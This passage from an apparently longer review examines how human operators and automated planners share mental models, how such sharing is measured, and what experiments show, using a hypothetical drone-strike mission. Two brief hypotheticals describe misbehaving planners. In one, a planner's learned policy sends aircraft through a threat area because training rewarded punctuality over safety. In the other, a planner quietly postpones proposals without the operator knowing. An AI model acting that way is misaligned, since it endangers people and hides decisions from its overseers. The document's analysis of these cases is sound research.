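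The planner may not provide even that clue. It can mention the battery only if its estimate of the operator's model includes a battery. If the estimate is just a copy of the planner's own data, the direct route is already optimal in that estimate, so the planner computes that no explanation is necessary.

### Reconciling in both directions

An obvious improvement is to let information travel both ways. Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, drop the assumption that either side starts with the correct model. In their framework, the person and the robot each have an incomplete set of facts about the task, and each predicts what the other will do. The aim is to find a set of explanations, some for the person and some for the robot, that minimises

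$$d(\pi^{H(R)}, \pi^R) + d(\pi^{R(H)}, \pi^H)$$

Here $\pi^R$ and $\pi^H$ are what the robot and the human will do, $\pi^{H(R)}$ is the human's prediction of the robot, and $\pi^{R(H)}$ is the robot's prediction of the human. The distance $d$ measures how far a prediction is from the behaviour. Reconciliation is complete when both distances fall below a set threshold.

A conversation begins when the person interrupts or when the robot asks why the person did something it did not predict. A large language model interprets the reply, works out whose facts are incomplete and suggests what to add. If the robot lacks a fact, the software updates its planning model and tells the person about the change. If the person lacks a fact, the robot states it and asks the person to repeat it.

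In the reversed example, the operator would object to the direct route and mention the battery. The planner would add the battery to its data, recalculate the direct route at 30 and propose the detour. If the operator vetoed the route without giving a reason, the system could prompt the operator for one.

But the formula rewards mutual prediction, and two parties can predict each other perfectly while sharing a false belief. If the battery had moved away since the commander's report, the operator and the planner would agree on the detour and waste 4. Moorman and colleagues proposed an experiment in which a person and a robot organise a dinner party, but reported no results. In their design, both sides start with correct but incomplete information, so combining what they know always gives the truth. A real planner would also need to settle conflicts, for example by checking each report's source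 and age.

A conversation also takes time, and an operator with 30 seconds to veto a strike may not have enough. Under management by exception, the system would at least have to delay the strike until it and the operator had resolved any disagreement.

A little evidence suggests that the direction of sharing matters. *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making* (2023), a doctoral dissertation, reports that one-way team models had mixed effects on performance, while two-way models improved it.

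### Why share a model at all?

The basic argument for sharing a mental model is that it lets each party predict what the other will do. An operator who knows that the planner will reassign a faulty aircraft's targets within a minute can answer a commander's question first and then review the new schedule. A planner that can predict when the operator will be busy could propose a change before then.

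Prediction also reduces the need to communicate, which helps most when workload is high. An operator who knows that an aircraft turns back when its fuel reaches a certain level doesn't need a message each time one turns back. An operator who didn't know this might mistake the turn for a fault and have to stop and investigate.

The benefit most relevant to automation bias is earlier detection of a mismatch, because a surprise can reveal that the other party lacks some information. Suppose the operator is 90% sure that the planner's data include the new missile battery. If they do, there is a 5% chance that the planner will still choose the direct route for some other reason. If they don't, the chance is 90%. When the planner proposes the direct route, the probability that its data lack the battery is

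$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 0.67$$

One proposal has raised the operator's suspicion from 10% to 67%. An operator who didn't know how the planner chooses routes would learn nothing from the same proposal. Software can use similar reasoning. Lindley and colleagues cite 2021 work in which Seo and colleagues used people's actions in simulated healthcare scenarios to infer that team members had different models.

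This works only if the operator knows about the battery and thinks about which route to expect. When neither the operator nor the planner has information about the battery, the operator expects the direct route, so nothing prompts a check.

The case for sharing mental models with machines also relies heavily on research about people. Andrews and colleagues concluded in 2022 that no version of the idea for human-AI teams had yet been quantitatively linked to better performance.

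### Is team knowledge in people's heads?

Cooke has questioned whether researchers should study a team by examining each member's mental model. In her view, known as *interactive team cognition*, a team's thinking consists largely of the interaction between its members, so researchers should study the team as a whole. People with very different models may work well together because they ask each other good questions, while two people with nearly identical models may still fail because neither speaks up at the right moment.

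Lindley and colleagues raise a related problem about long projects that people share with AI agents. Everyone may have access to the same plans and records, but the significance of those records can change over time. For example, the operator might instruct the planner at ten o'clock to strike target 3 first because it threatens a convoy. At noon the convoy turns back. The planner still has an accurate record of the instruction, but the reason for it no longer applies.

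Lindley and colleagues use the term *coordination continuity* for how well collaborators maintain a workable basis for acting together as they work. They describe a cycle in which a team builds an understanding, acts on it, drifts from it and has to rebuild it. AI agents may be poorly equipped to rebuild it. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shaikh and colleagues in which language models did less than people to establish common ground in conversation and seemed to respond as if it already existed. They also cite a 2026 finding by Gloaguen and colleagues that giving agents files of background context raised costs without generally improving their success.

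Their own evidence is more limited. It comes from a scientific team, a machine-learning research team and their experience with an environment for working with agents. They call these cases illustrative and have not yet tested the framework on new ones.

One reply to Cooke is that interaction draws on what people already know. Andrews and colleagues treat shared models as the knowledge that makes a team's joint thinking possible, and note that good communication and good shared models can reinforce each other. Operators also have to rely mostly on existing knowledge when a veto window leaves no time for a conversation. Cooke's objection is more convincing against the idea that a single briefing or training course can create a lasting shared model. In the convoy example, the planner would need to store the reason along with the instruction, and someone would still have to tell it that the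 convoy had turned back.

### Is the machine a teammate or a tool?

The term "shared mental model" comes from research on teams, and not everyone accepts that a machine can belong to one. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, argue that as AI advances, machines must act as effective teammates and not merely as tools. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces the dispute to the early 1960s, when J. C. R. Licklider imagined the computer as a colleague and Douglas Engelbart as part of a system for extending human abilities. According to Tong, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman now rejects the idea of the machine as a teammate and wants designers to build powerful tools that leave people in control and make clear who is responsible.

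Thinking of a machine as a teammate can give operators a bad model of it. Andrews and colleagues describe research in which giving a software agent a human-like appearance led people to expect it to behave like a human. A human colleague who had read the commander's message about the missile battery would surely mention it when planning the route. An operator who expects the same of the planner may conclude that the corridor is safe if the planner doesn't mention the battery. A review by Schmutz, Outland and colleagues also found that adding an AI teammate often reduces coordination, communication and trust.

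Most of the benefits of a shared mental model don't depend on calling the machine a teammate. Jonker and colleagues' definition requires only that the two sides give the same answers to relevant questions. An operator can predict what a tool will do, learn its limits and correct its data, and the tool can display the assumptions behind its plan. None of this requires the operator to credit the tool with loyalty or responsibility.

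The two views differ in practice when a machine acts on its model of the operator. Suppose the planner estimates that the operator is overloaded and postpones a proposal to change the schedule. A considerate colleague might do the same, and the delay could prevent a mistake. But the operator would not know a decision was waiting, and the estimate could be wrong. A designer who thinks of the planner as a tool would probably let the operator set the rule for postponing proposals and have the planner display how many were waiting.

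## How is a shared mental model measured?

An operator and a planner may seem to share a mental model only because nothing has yet exposed a difference. To check whether they do, researchers have to draw out each party's model (elicitation), put both into the same form (representation) and calculate how closely they match (comparison). The type of measure affected the strength of the link between shared models and team performance in a 2010 meta-analysis cited by UC San Diego's *shared mental model*, a guide to research on the concept.

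Researchers cannot observe a mental model directly. Andrews and colleagues borrow the psychologist Donald Norman's distinction between a system, its designer's model of it, a user's mental model of it, and a researcher's model of the user's mental model. Every study reports the researcher's model, and the method used to produce that model limits its accuracy.

### Drawing out the operator's model

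In a relatedness rating, the operator scores how closely two concepts, such as fuel and route, go together. The scores are easy to compare, but they don't show why the operator chose them. An operator who knows that longer routes use more fuel and one who wrongly thinks they use less could both give the pair the highest score. The number of pairs to rate also grows quickly as concepts are added, and 20 concepts make 190 pairs.

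Card sorting is quicker. The operator sorts cards with concept names on them into piles of related concepts. But if each card can go in only one pile, an operator who puts "route" with "fuel" cannot also put it in a separate pile with "threat". On a concept map, the operator draws and labels the links between concepts, so the map can include reasons, such as "low fuel makes the aircraft turn back". But operators may leave out links that seem too obvious to draw, and a researcher has to judge whether two differently worded links mean the same thing.

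Self-report questionnaires ask people how well they and their teammates understand each other. Andrews and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Hanna and Richards in which people who reported better shared models with a virtual agent also trusted it more, but the study relied only on participants' own ratings. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) used a standard questionnaire in one study and, in another, counted language that described the work as a team effort as a sign of a shared model. Both methods can miss a real difference, such as when an operator feels that they and a planner understand each other, but the planner still has a cancelled target on its list.

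Researchers can instead describe a situation and ask the operator what the planner will do. This suits Jonker and colleagues' definition of sharing, which depends on whether two models give the same answers. According to Andrews and colleagues, most researchers agree that studies should measure the expectations a model produces, not how people hold it. However, an operator can predict correctly for the wrong reason and then predict incorrectly in a situation the researchers didn't test.

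Researchers can measure what an operator knows while working by pausing the task and asking questions. In the best-known version, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique of 1995, they stop a simulation from time to time and ask about the current situation. The answers measure situation awareness, from which researchers can only infer the mental model. An operator who doesn't know that an aircraft has a fault may misunderstand how faults appear on the display, or may have been looking at the chat window. The technique also needs a simulation, because researchers can't pause a real mission.

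Methods that question operators cover only what the researcher thought to ask, and the questions can change the answers. An operator who is asked "Does the planner read chat messages?" may start to wonder about it for the first time. Records of behaviour, such as eye movements, avoid this problem but are hard to interpret. A glance at the chat window doesn't show what the operator understood, and tiredness or a heavy workload can change where people look.

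Some studies don't elicit people's mental models at all. Andrews and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment that treated giving people shared displays as giving them a shared task model, without checking what they had learned from the displays.

Researchers have not settled on a standard method for measuring shared mental models. In 2018, Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues reported in *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* that the field had no agreed set of measures for human-machine teams. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies of people's mental models of AI and found that researchers chose methods more by the type of system and the habits of their own community than by theory. They add that the methods rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes their results hard to compare.

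### Comparing two models with Pathfinder

The Pathfinder method reduces relatedness ratings to a network of concepts. Suppose an operator rates how closely four concepts from the four-aircraft mission are related, and the researcher converts the ratings to distances, where a lower number means a closer relation. Fuel is 1 from route, threat and deadline are each 2 from route, and every other pair is 5 apart.

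In its most common setting, Pathfinder removes a direct link between two concepts if an indirect path connects them in steps that are each shorter than that link. The direct distance from fuel to threat is 5, but the path through route has steps of 1 and 2, so Pathfinder removes the direct link. It removes the other two long links for the same reason. The operator's network then has three links: fuel–route, threat–route and deadline–route.

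This example assumes for now that researchers have obtained similar ratings for the planner, and that its network links fuel with route, threat with route, and deadline with fuel. The operator thinks of a deadline mainly as a limit on which routes are possible, while the planner relates it mainly to fuel use, because flying faster burns more fuel.

*Pathfinder Networks*, a guide to the software, describes a measure called closeness, which compares each concept's neighbours in the two networks and averages the results. One way to compare them is to divide the number of neighbours that appear in both networks by the number that appear in at least one.

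| Concept | Operator's neighbours | Planner's neighbours | Shared ÷ all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | route | route, deadline | 1/2 |
| Threat | route | route | 1 |
| Deadline | route | fuel | 0 |
| Route | fuel, threat, deadline | fuel, threat | 2/3 |

The average is

$$\frac{1/2 + 1 + 0 + 2/3}{4} \approx 0.54$$

The current software uses a simpler measure, which divides the number of links the networks share by the number found in either. Here that is 2/4, or 0.5. Its advantage is that researchers can calculate how high the score would be by chance. If two networks each had three links placed at random among the six possible, they would share two or more links half the time. A score of 0.5 on four concepts is therefore no evidence of a shared model, and a real study would need many more concepts.

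The software can also check whether one person's ratings are consistent. If someone rates fuel and route as having similar relations to every other concept, they should also rate the two as closely related to each other. Very low consistency may mean that the person rated carelessly or didn't understand the concepts.

### Adding a reference model

Researchers have to compare each network with a reference model to find out whose model is right, because neither similarity score shows this. The table below uses the closeness measure with three possible references. All three include the fuel–route and threat–route links and differ only in the link to deadline.

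| Reference links deadline to | Operator's accuracy | Planner's accuracy | Similarity of operator and planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Fuel | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Threat | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The similarity between the operator's and the planner's models is the same whether the operator is right, the planner is right or both are wrong. The reference model used to judge accuracy can also be wrong. Jonker and colleagues distinguish a theoretically ideal model, which may be hard to work out, from a trained expert's model. An expert who learned the job by using the planner may have picked up its mistakes.

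Even a perfect match with a good reference would not cover most of what an operator needs to know to catch an error. The operator and the planner may both link threats closely to routes but differ on whether a missile battery covers a particular corridor. Researchers have to ask about such facts separately.

When they do, a measure that Cooke calls *knowledge distribution* is more useful than similarity or average accuracy. It counts how many of the important facts at least one team member knows. In the earlier example of ten facts, operators A and C were equally accurate, but A and the planner together covered only eight facts, while C and the planner covered all ten. Good coverage makes it possible to catch an error, but the operator still has to notice the conflict and act on it.

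### What does the machine "believe"?

The Pathfinder example assumed that researchers could obtain the planner's ratings. Most planners cannot answer a questionnaire, and the possible substitutes can give conflicting results. Suppose a mission has three threat areas, and researchers want to know whether the planner "believes" that aircraft must stay out of them.

- The designer's specification requires every route to avoid every threat area.
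- The planner's explicit store of beliefs lists areas 1 and 2. Area 3 is missing because a commander reported it only in the chat window.
- The planner's learned policy always avoids area 1, but sends aircraft through area 2 when they are running late, because its training rewarded punctuality more than safety.

An operator who had studied the specification would agree with it completely and still be surprised by the planner's routes. To test whether the operator can predict the planner, researchers should compare the operator's answers with the planner's behaviour. To learn why a route is wrong, they also need the specification and the belief store. The planner routes through area 3 because it is missing data, which the operator can supply. It routes through area 2 because of its training, which the operator probably cannot correct during the mission.

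An entry in a belief store may also have no effect on the plan. Researchers can test this by deleting area 2 from the store and running the planner again. If the route stays the same, the entry did not affect that route, although it might affect others. Repeating such tests with changes in fuel, deadlines and threats could produce something like a Pathfinder network for the planner. But that network would be based on how much each quantity affects the plan, while the operator's is based on ratings of how closely two ideas seem related. A mismatch between the networks could therefore come from the difference in method.

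Software agents built on language models can answer a questionnaire, but their answers may not match how they act when they plan. Developers also give agents written context such as goal files, specifications and records of decisions, as Lindley and colleagues describe. People can compare these files with their own understanding. However, the files show only what information the agent had, not whether it affected the agent's actions.

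A complete comparison would also have to cover both the person's model of the machine and the machine's model of the person. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) calls the first a mental model and the second a *user model*. If the machine has no user model, researchers can test only how well the person understands the machine.

*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) found few experiments that had tried to quantify shared mental models between people and machines, and attributed this to the difficulty of defining the machine's model and the limits of the methods for measuring a shared one. Chen and colleagues describe a study that compared all-human teams with teams that included software agents. The study could not evaluate the agents' mental models.

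### Detecting discrepancies in conversation

Questionnaires and ratings usually describe a team before or after its work. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *Are you with me?*, used what people said to each other during a task to look for differences between their mental models. They sorted the differences into four types, shown here with examples from the four-aircraft mission.

| Type | Meaning | Example |
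|---|---|---|
| Belief contradiction | One party believes something and the other believes the opposite | The operator thinks a corridor is closed, and the planner lists it as open |
| Omission | One party's model lacks something the other knows | The operator knows that headquarters cancelled target 3, and the planner has no record of it |
| False belief | Established facts contradict a belief | The planner lists a missile battery that has been destroyed |
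| Unsupported belief | Nothing available confirms or contradicts a belief | The operator suspects that a battery has moved, but has no report about it |

Twenty pairs of people played a video game in which they had to find and photograph objects. One partner, the Spotter, had written descriptions of the objects but could not see far. The other, the Photographer, had strong binoculars but depended on the Spotter's spoken descriptions. Each pair played four eight-minute levels. A language model transcribed the conversations and human annotators corrected the transcripts. Another language-model system then tracked what each partner believed and counted the discrepancies.

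Kowalyshyn and Scheutz found 1,447 discrepancies, ranging from 44 to 176 per pair. Omissions were by far the most common type, while false and unsupported beliefs were rare. They then used each pair's average count over the first three levels to predict its count on the fourth. The predicted and actual counts correlated at 0.56 (p = 0.01). They warn that this may show only that some pairs consistently have more discrepancies than others.

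The correlation also doesn't show that discrepancies harm performance. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked for this by comparing just two pairs. The pair with fewer discrepancies scored 8 out of 19 for identifying targets, and the pair with more scored 5. They describe this as a strong correlation, but any two pairs that differ on both measures will show a perfect correlation, either positive or negative. The accuracy of the counts is also uncertain, because the claim that the system matches human annotators comes from separate work that was still under review.

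No machine took part as a teammate, so the study shows at most that software can find discrepancies in conversations between people. If the software were used on an operator and a planner, it would have no conversation to analyse when the operator approved a plan without comment, as over-reliant operators often do. And if the operator and the planner shared a false belief, they wouldn't contradict each other, so the software could detect the error only by checking against established facts. If it had those facts, it could correct the planner directly.

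### A benchmark for common ground

*Common ground* is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people in a conversation share and know that they share. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people build it with an AI model as they do with one another. They adapted a puzzle that earlier researchers had used with pairs of people. A Helper sees a pattern of four pieces and tells a Worker how to recreate it. The Worker cannot see the pattern and has 24 pieces, many of which look alike.

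Poelitz and colleagues had forty people each solve a practice puzzle and four others by text chat with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model already old by 2026. Half the participants were Helpers and half were Workers, with GPT-4.1 taking the other role. In half of each group, the Helper received a picture of the Worker's progress (the shared view), while in the other half the Helper had only the chat. The same pieces recurred from puzzle to puzzle, so a pair could develop short names for them. The researchers recorded whether the finished pattern was correct and how many words each side used. They also had another language model label each message as presenting a piece, asking for clarification, repairing a misunderstanding or accepting what the partner had said.

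As in earlier research on human pairs, the shared view led to significantly more correct patterns. But the human-AI pairs did not become more accurate with practice. Human pairs usually talk more when they lack a shared view, to make up for what they cannot see, whereas the human-AI pairs used about as many words either way. When a person instructed the AI, both sides made fewer clarifications and repairs without a shared view than with one. Poelitz and colleagues had expected the opposite.

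A possible explanation appears in the chat logs. When one Worker asked whether a piece was in the right place, the AI answered that it could not see the Worker's progress and went straight on to the next piece. One Helper told the AI to rotate a piece by 90 degrees, then had to repeat the correction when the piece came up again in the next puzzle. People adapted to the AI more readily than it adapted to them. Some began to use the identification numbers it had introduced for the pieces.

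These results show that an indirect measure can be misleading. Between people, using fewer words over time is a standard sign of growing common ground. When the AI was the Helper and had no shared view, it also used fewer words from one puzzle to the next, but Poelitz and colleagues attribute this to a failure to ask for and give clarification. A researcher who counted only words would have mistaken this failure for growing common ground. Poelitz and colleagues stress that the results apply to one model with one set of instructions. Each combination of role and view also had only ten participants.

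### What a test of error detection needs

None of these measurements shows whether a shared model helps an operator catch a planner's errors. To test that, researchers have to measure the models separately from performance. Poelitz and colleagues treat successful coordination as evidence of common ground, which is reasonable for a benchmark. But researchers who infer a shared model from good teamwork cannot use the same teamwork to show that shared models improve it.

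The test also has to measure the operator's model before the planner's proposal appears. Suppose an operator agrees with the planner on 6 of 10 facts, then sees a proposal, trusts it and adopts the planner's view of 3 more. A questionnaire given at that point would show agreement on 9 of 10. If the proposal was wrong, the study would seem to show that the operator accepted it because the models were similar, even though 3 of the 9 agreements came from accepting it. Agreement before the proposal can also be used as a measure on its own.

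Finally, the planner must sometimes be wrong. If it is right about all ten facts, an operator who agrees with it on eight is also right about eight. Similarity and accuracy are then equal, so the study cannot separate the effect of agreeing with the planner from the effect of knowing the truth. The operator must also have access to evidence of the planner's errors, or failing to catch them would not be over-reliance.

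In the four-aircraft mission, researchers could train half the operators in how the planner works, then ask all of them to predict its choices in sample situations. During the mission, the simulation would pause after a commander reported a new missile battery but before the planner proposed a route. The operator would answer questions about the threats and choose a route. The planner would then propose its own, sometimes one that ignored the battery. Researchers would record how many wrong proposals each group accepted and how many right ones it rejected.

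The questions might alert operators to the battery. To measure that effect, some operators in each group should fly the same mission without pauses.

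## Do teams with shared mental models perform better?

Human teams whose members have similar mental models tend to work together better and achieve more, though most of the evidence is correlational. Mathieu, Goodwin and Heffner (2000), in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, studied 56 pairs of undergraduates who flew a series of missions in a PC flight-combat simulation. Each student separately rated how closely concepts were related, and an algorithm compared the partners' ratings as networks. The researchers measured models of the task and models of the team separately.

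Similarity in either kind of model predicted better teamwork and performance afterwards. Once Mathieu and colleagues accounted for how well a pair worked together, the similarity of their models no longer predicted performance. This fits the idea that similar models improve results by helping people coordinate. If so, an operator who only approves or vetoes a planner's proposals may benefit less from similar models, because the two have little teamwork to improve.

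Measuring the models before the later missions makes it less likely that good performance caused the similarity. But the researchers did not decide which pairs would have similar models, so something else could explain both the similarity and the performance. For example, two students who each understand the simulation correctly will agree with each other and will also fly well. Their performance might then come from the accuracy of their models rather than the similarity.

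### How strong is the link?

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, combined 23 studies covering 1,511 teams. Shared mental models were associated with better performance however researchers measured the models, though the strength of the association varied. The association with team process, which includes coordinating, planning and helping one another, depended much more on how the models were measured.

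| How researchers drew out the models | Studies | Teams | Correlation with team process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness ratings | 6 | 271 | 0.27 |
| Card sorting or concept mapping | 3 | 208 | 0.17 |
| Questionnaires | 5 | 302 | −0.05 |
| All studies of team process | 17 | 1,238 | 0.22 |

These correlations include a correction for measurement error. A correlation of 0.22 is modest. If similarity and teamwork are both normally distributed, a team with above-average similarity has about a 57% chance of above-average teamwork, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

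DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus concluded that only methods that capture how people organise their knowledge can predict team process. The Pathfinder method gave the highest correlation, at 0.31, but from only three studies with 116 teams in total. Before correction the figure was 0.28, with a 95% range of roughly 0.10 to 0.44 from sampling error alone, so Pathfinder's advantage over card sorting could be chance. Results varied widely across the questionnaire studies, so their near-zero average could combine real effects in both directions.

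The meta-analysis left out studies that compared people's models only with an expert's. Its results therefore concern how similar teammates' models are, not how accurate, and cannot show whether teams with shared models notice more errors.

Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017) set out to update an earlier meta-analysis of the wider topic of team cognition, for which researchers had used more than 50 terms. Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning team cognition*, analysed 107 studies and found that how strongly team cognition was linked to performance depended partly on the team's composition. An average from human teams may therefore not hold for a team of one person and a planner.

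### Two robots with one store of beliefs

Researchers can avoid some of the problems of correlation by building a shared model into some machines and not others. Gervits, Thurston and colleagues did this in *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates* (2020), using the framework by Scheutz, DeLoach and Adams, which represents beliefs, goals and roles explicitly.

Each participant played an astronaut in a virtual spacecraft orbiting Mars with two robots. The main task was to mark rocks and radiation zones on a map, using coordinates that a rover announced once a minute. Meanwhile, fuel tubes in the spacecraft's three wings kept getting damaged. The participant had to switch off a damaged tube before a robot could repair it, then switch it back on.

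The robots patrolled the wings without instructions. When a robot found damage, it went to the worst-affected tube and repaired it if it was off or told the participant if it was still on. It then moved to a wing where, according to its stored beliefs, the other robot was not working. The participant could override either robot with a spoken command.

In one condition, the two robots shared a store of beliefs and goals, so each had current information about the other's position and the tubes it had checked. In the comparison condition, each robot had its own store and could not communicate with the other. Participants could pass information between the robots by speaking to them, but generally didn't.

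| Average result | Separate stores | Shared store |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 5.60 | 9.51 |
| Accuracy on the map | 63% | 81% |
| Length of session | 516 seconds | 689 seconds |
| Damaged tubes repaired | 35% | 54% |
| Time to repair a tube | 160 seconds | 138 seconds |

The overall score, which multiplies map accuracy by session length, was 70% higher with the shared store. Sessions were shortest for people who repaired nothing. Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the one in time to repair a tube. Participants' ratings of their workload and situation awareness did not differ between the conditions. Gervits and colleagues had predicted this because they expected people to put any effort they saved into the map.

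The size of the gain is uncertain. The researchers recruited 36 people but analysed only 26, 13 in each condition. They excluded two for technical problems and eight for failing to follow instructions, which they inferred from a very short session or a score of zero on the map. The experiment also measured session length and map score as outcomes. If the shared store prevented some people from doing that badly, excluding the people who did would distort the comparison.

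The researchers suggested that more accurate answers from the robots had brought participants' mental models closer to the robots' own, but they could not confirm this because they did not measure participants' models. They compared their system to existing designs in which several programs work from one central record. The experiment supports giving machines a common record, but it provides little evidence about what a person needs to know.

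The robots with separate stores were sometimes wrong. One might travel for 30 seconds to a wing that the other had just finished. When the participant asked which tubes needed repair, a robot might leave out damage that only the other had seen. The shared store made such errors less common. Gervits and colleagues did not plant any wrong advice or record whether participants noticed outdated answers, so the gain is not evidence that sharing helps people catch a machine's mistakes.

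### Less repeated work, but no lighter workload

*Shared Mental Models to Support Distributed Human-Robot Teaming in Space* (Gervits, Fong and Scheutz, 2018) had already found a similar pattern in an online experiment. Seventy people each supervised two simulated robots on a spacecraft. The robots had to find six tools and shut off ten damaged panels. For half the participants, the robots behaved as if they shared a store of information, while for the other half, each robot recorded only its own actions.

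Teams with the shared information finished in 8.2 minutes on average, compared with 10.0 for the others, mainly because their robots repeated less work. Robots without the information repeated an average of 49 actions that the other robot had already completed, such as searching the same toolbox, while robots with it repeated about 2. A comparison with robots that used a simple checklist of completed actions would show whether the rest of the framework added anything.

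The researchers found no significant difference in workload or situation awareness among the 56 people who completed the surveys, though they had expected lower workload and better awareness. Operators with the better-informed robots intervened less often (11 times instead of 17), but this could be chance (p = 0.075). Intervening less is good when the robots are right, but when they are wrong, it could mean that the operator has stopped supervising.

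The robots' cameras, grippers and sensors failed on a fixed schedule during the mission, and the display turned the relevant status box red each time. The experiment therefore tested whether people could work around failures that the display showed, not whether they could find one that it did not show.

In 2024, Edgar, Aygun and colleagues, in *Towards Genuine Robot Teammates*, returned to the damaged tubes and asked whether robots should do more with the information they share. Both robots used a common store in every condition, so the experiment did not test the effect of sharing. Each of the 23 people in the analysis worked with three kinds of robot:

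- Reactive robots patrolled silently and gave information only when the participant asked.
- Active robots also reported damage that they found.
- Proactive robots reported damage, offered to repair the worst tube, and reminded the participant to switch it off.

Teams repaired 21% of damaged tubes with reactive robots, 25% with active robots and 36% with proactive ones. Only the difference between reactive and proactive robots was statistically significant. Reporting damage without offering to act on it made little measurable difference, perhaps because the participant still had to remember the tube and choose a robot to send.

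Participants rated their workload about the same in all three conditions, but their pupils, which widen with mental effort, suggested a lower workload with active and proactive robots. Edgar and colleagues trusted the pupil measurements more. Their statistics imply that they treated about 900 measurements, 20 from each of 15 people in each condition, as independent. Measurements from the same person tend to be alike, so the evidence for lower workload is weaker than the reported p-value (below 0.0001) suggests.

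The proactive robots asked the participant a yes-or-no question, much as a planner does under management by consent. A participant who always said yes would probably have done well in this experiment, because the robots' damage reports were accurate. If some proposals had been wrong, the same habit would have led to commission errors. Edgar and colleagues found no drop in self-rated situation awareness, but a person can feel well informed while approving proposals without checking them.

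### Swapping roles with a robot

The robots in these experiments shared information mainly with each other. In *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) tried to bring a robot's model and a person's closer together through cross-training, a method from human teams in which members temporarily do one another's jobs. The person placed screws in three positions and the robot drilled them. Some people liked to place all the screws first, while others wanted each one drilled before placing the next.

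The robot's model was a *Markov decision process*, a standard mathematical description of decisions with uncertain results. It had four parts:

- the possible states *s* of the task, such as two screws placed and one drilled
- the actions *a* that the robot could take
- the probability *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) that the task would move from state *s* to state *s′* after the robot took action *a*
- the reward *R*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*

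The only uncertainty in this task was what the person would do next, so the probabilities *T* were the robot's model of the person's role. The rewards determined the robot's policy, which was its own role.

Training in a virtual environment alternated between two phases. In the first, the person and robot did their normal jobs, and the software updated *T* from what the person did. In the second, they swapped roles. The person chose the drilling actions, and the software increased the reward for each action chosen. The robot played the person's part using its current estimate of *T*, so the person could also see which actions the robot's model predicted they would take.

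Nikolaidis and Shah measured convergence by the robot's remaining uncertainty about the person's next action, known as the *entropy rate*:

$$H = -\sum_{s} \mu(s) \sum_{s'} T(s, \pi(s), s') \log T(s, \pi(s), s')$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the action that the person wanted the robot to take in state *s*, and $\mu(s)$ is how often that state occurs. Suppose that in some state the person might place either of two screws next. The uncertainty is 1 bit if the model gives each screw a probability of 50%, and 0.47 bits if it gives one of them 90%. The researchers also measured similarity, the share of the robot's actions that matched the sequence the person had written down as best.

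One study compared cross-training with reward feedback, in which the person rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad and the robot learned from the ratings. Among 36 participants, cross-training led to greater convergence (p = 0.04) and similarity (p < 0.01) between the person's and robot's mental models. During the task itself, person and robot moved at the same time 71% more, and the person spent 41% less time idle. People also trusted the cross-trained robot more and thought it performed better.

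This study comes closer to testing a model shared between a person and a machine, but swapping roles also let people show the robot exactly what to do, while a rating indicated only whether one action was good. The robot may simply have learned more from demonstrations. Researchers could test this by letting people demonstrate the robot's job without the robot ever taking theirs.

The researchers deliberately gave the robot a policy that differed from the participant's preference, so the robot started out "wrong" only by that standard. The participant therefore had no hidden error to miss, whereas an operator can miss a cancelled target. Any sensible order for the screws would work if both followed it, so the task only required a shared convention, and similar models are enough for that.

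Nikolaidis and Shah cite earlier research in which human teams with similar mental models outperformed teams whose models were more accurate but less similar. This finding supports adapting a robot to its partner's way of working, but it would be a poor reason to adapt an operator's beliefs about missile batteries to a planner's data.

### A planner with adjustable objectives

An operator and a planner can also disagree about what a good plan should achieve. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (2012), Clare, Cummings and colleagues let operators change a planner's objective during a mission. The planner was the same kind of bidding planner used in the MIT experiment described earlier.

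Operators could prioritize five things: covering new ground, doing searches they had requested, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets, and saving fuel. Of the 30 participants, 10 could select any combination, 10 could select only one at a time, and 10 had a planner with a fixed objective. Each participant flew two 20-minute missions, and in one of them new orders arrived every five minutes.

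The three groups did not differ significantly in the area they searched, the targets they found and tracked, or the hostile targets they destroyed. With ten people in each group, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

Situation awareness did differ between groups. Clare and colleagues measured it partly by how accurately operators answered questions in a chat window. Operators who could combine objectives did better than those limited to one (p = 0.013) and probably better than those with a fixed objective (p = 0.057).

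A second measure was closer to correcting a machine's information. Some targets first appeared as "unknown", and a chat message later revealed whether they were hostile or friendly. The operator had to notice the message and update the target. Both groups with adjustable objectives did this more accurately than the group with a fixed one. In the earlier examples, someone similarly had to update the planner when headquarters cancelled a target. But the "unknown" label gave operators a reason to look for more information, which they would not get from a cancelled target that still appeared as valid.

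Clare and colleagues suggested that setting objectives kept operators more involved in the mission. They did not measure the operators' mental models, so it is unclear whether operators understood the planner better or simply paid more attention.

Three of the ten operators in the single-objective group also made a serious error that none of the other 20 participants made. They destroyed a hostile target when their orders forbade it. The planner sent the armed aircraft after hostile targets only if the operator had selected that objective, and the operator had to approve each launch. These three had therefore selected the wrong objective and then approved the result, which differs from accepting a machine's mistake. A planner can share an operator's goal exactly and still produce a forbidden strike if the operator has the goal wrong.

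The single-objective group changed its settings an average of 28 times per mission, compared with 12 for the group that could combine objectives. Clare and colleagues thought the extra interaction had made mistakes more likely, but acknowledged that inexperience or poor training could have been to blame.

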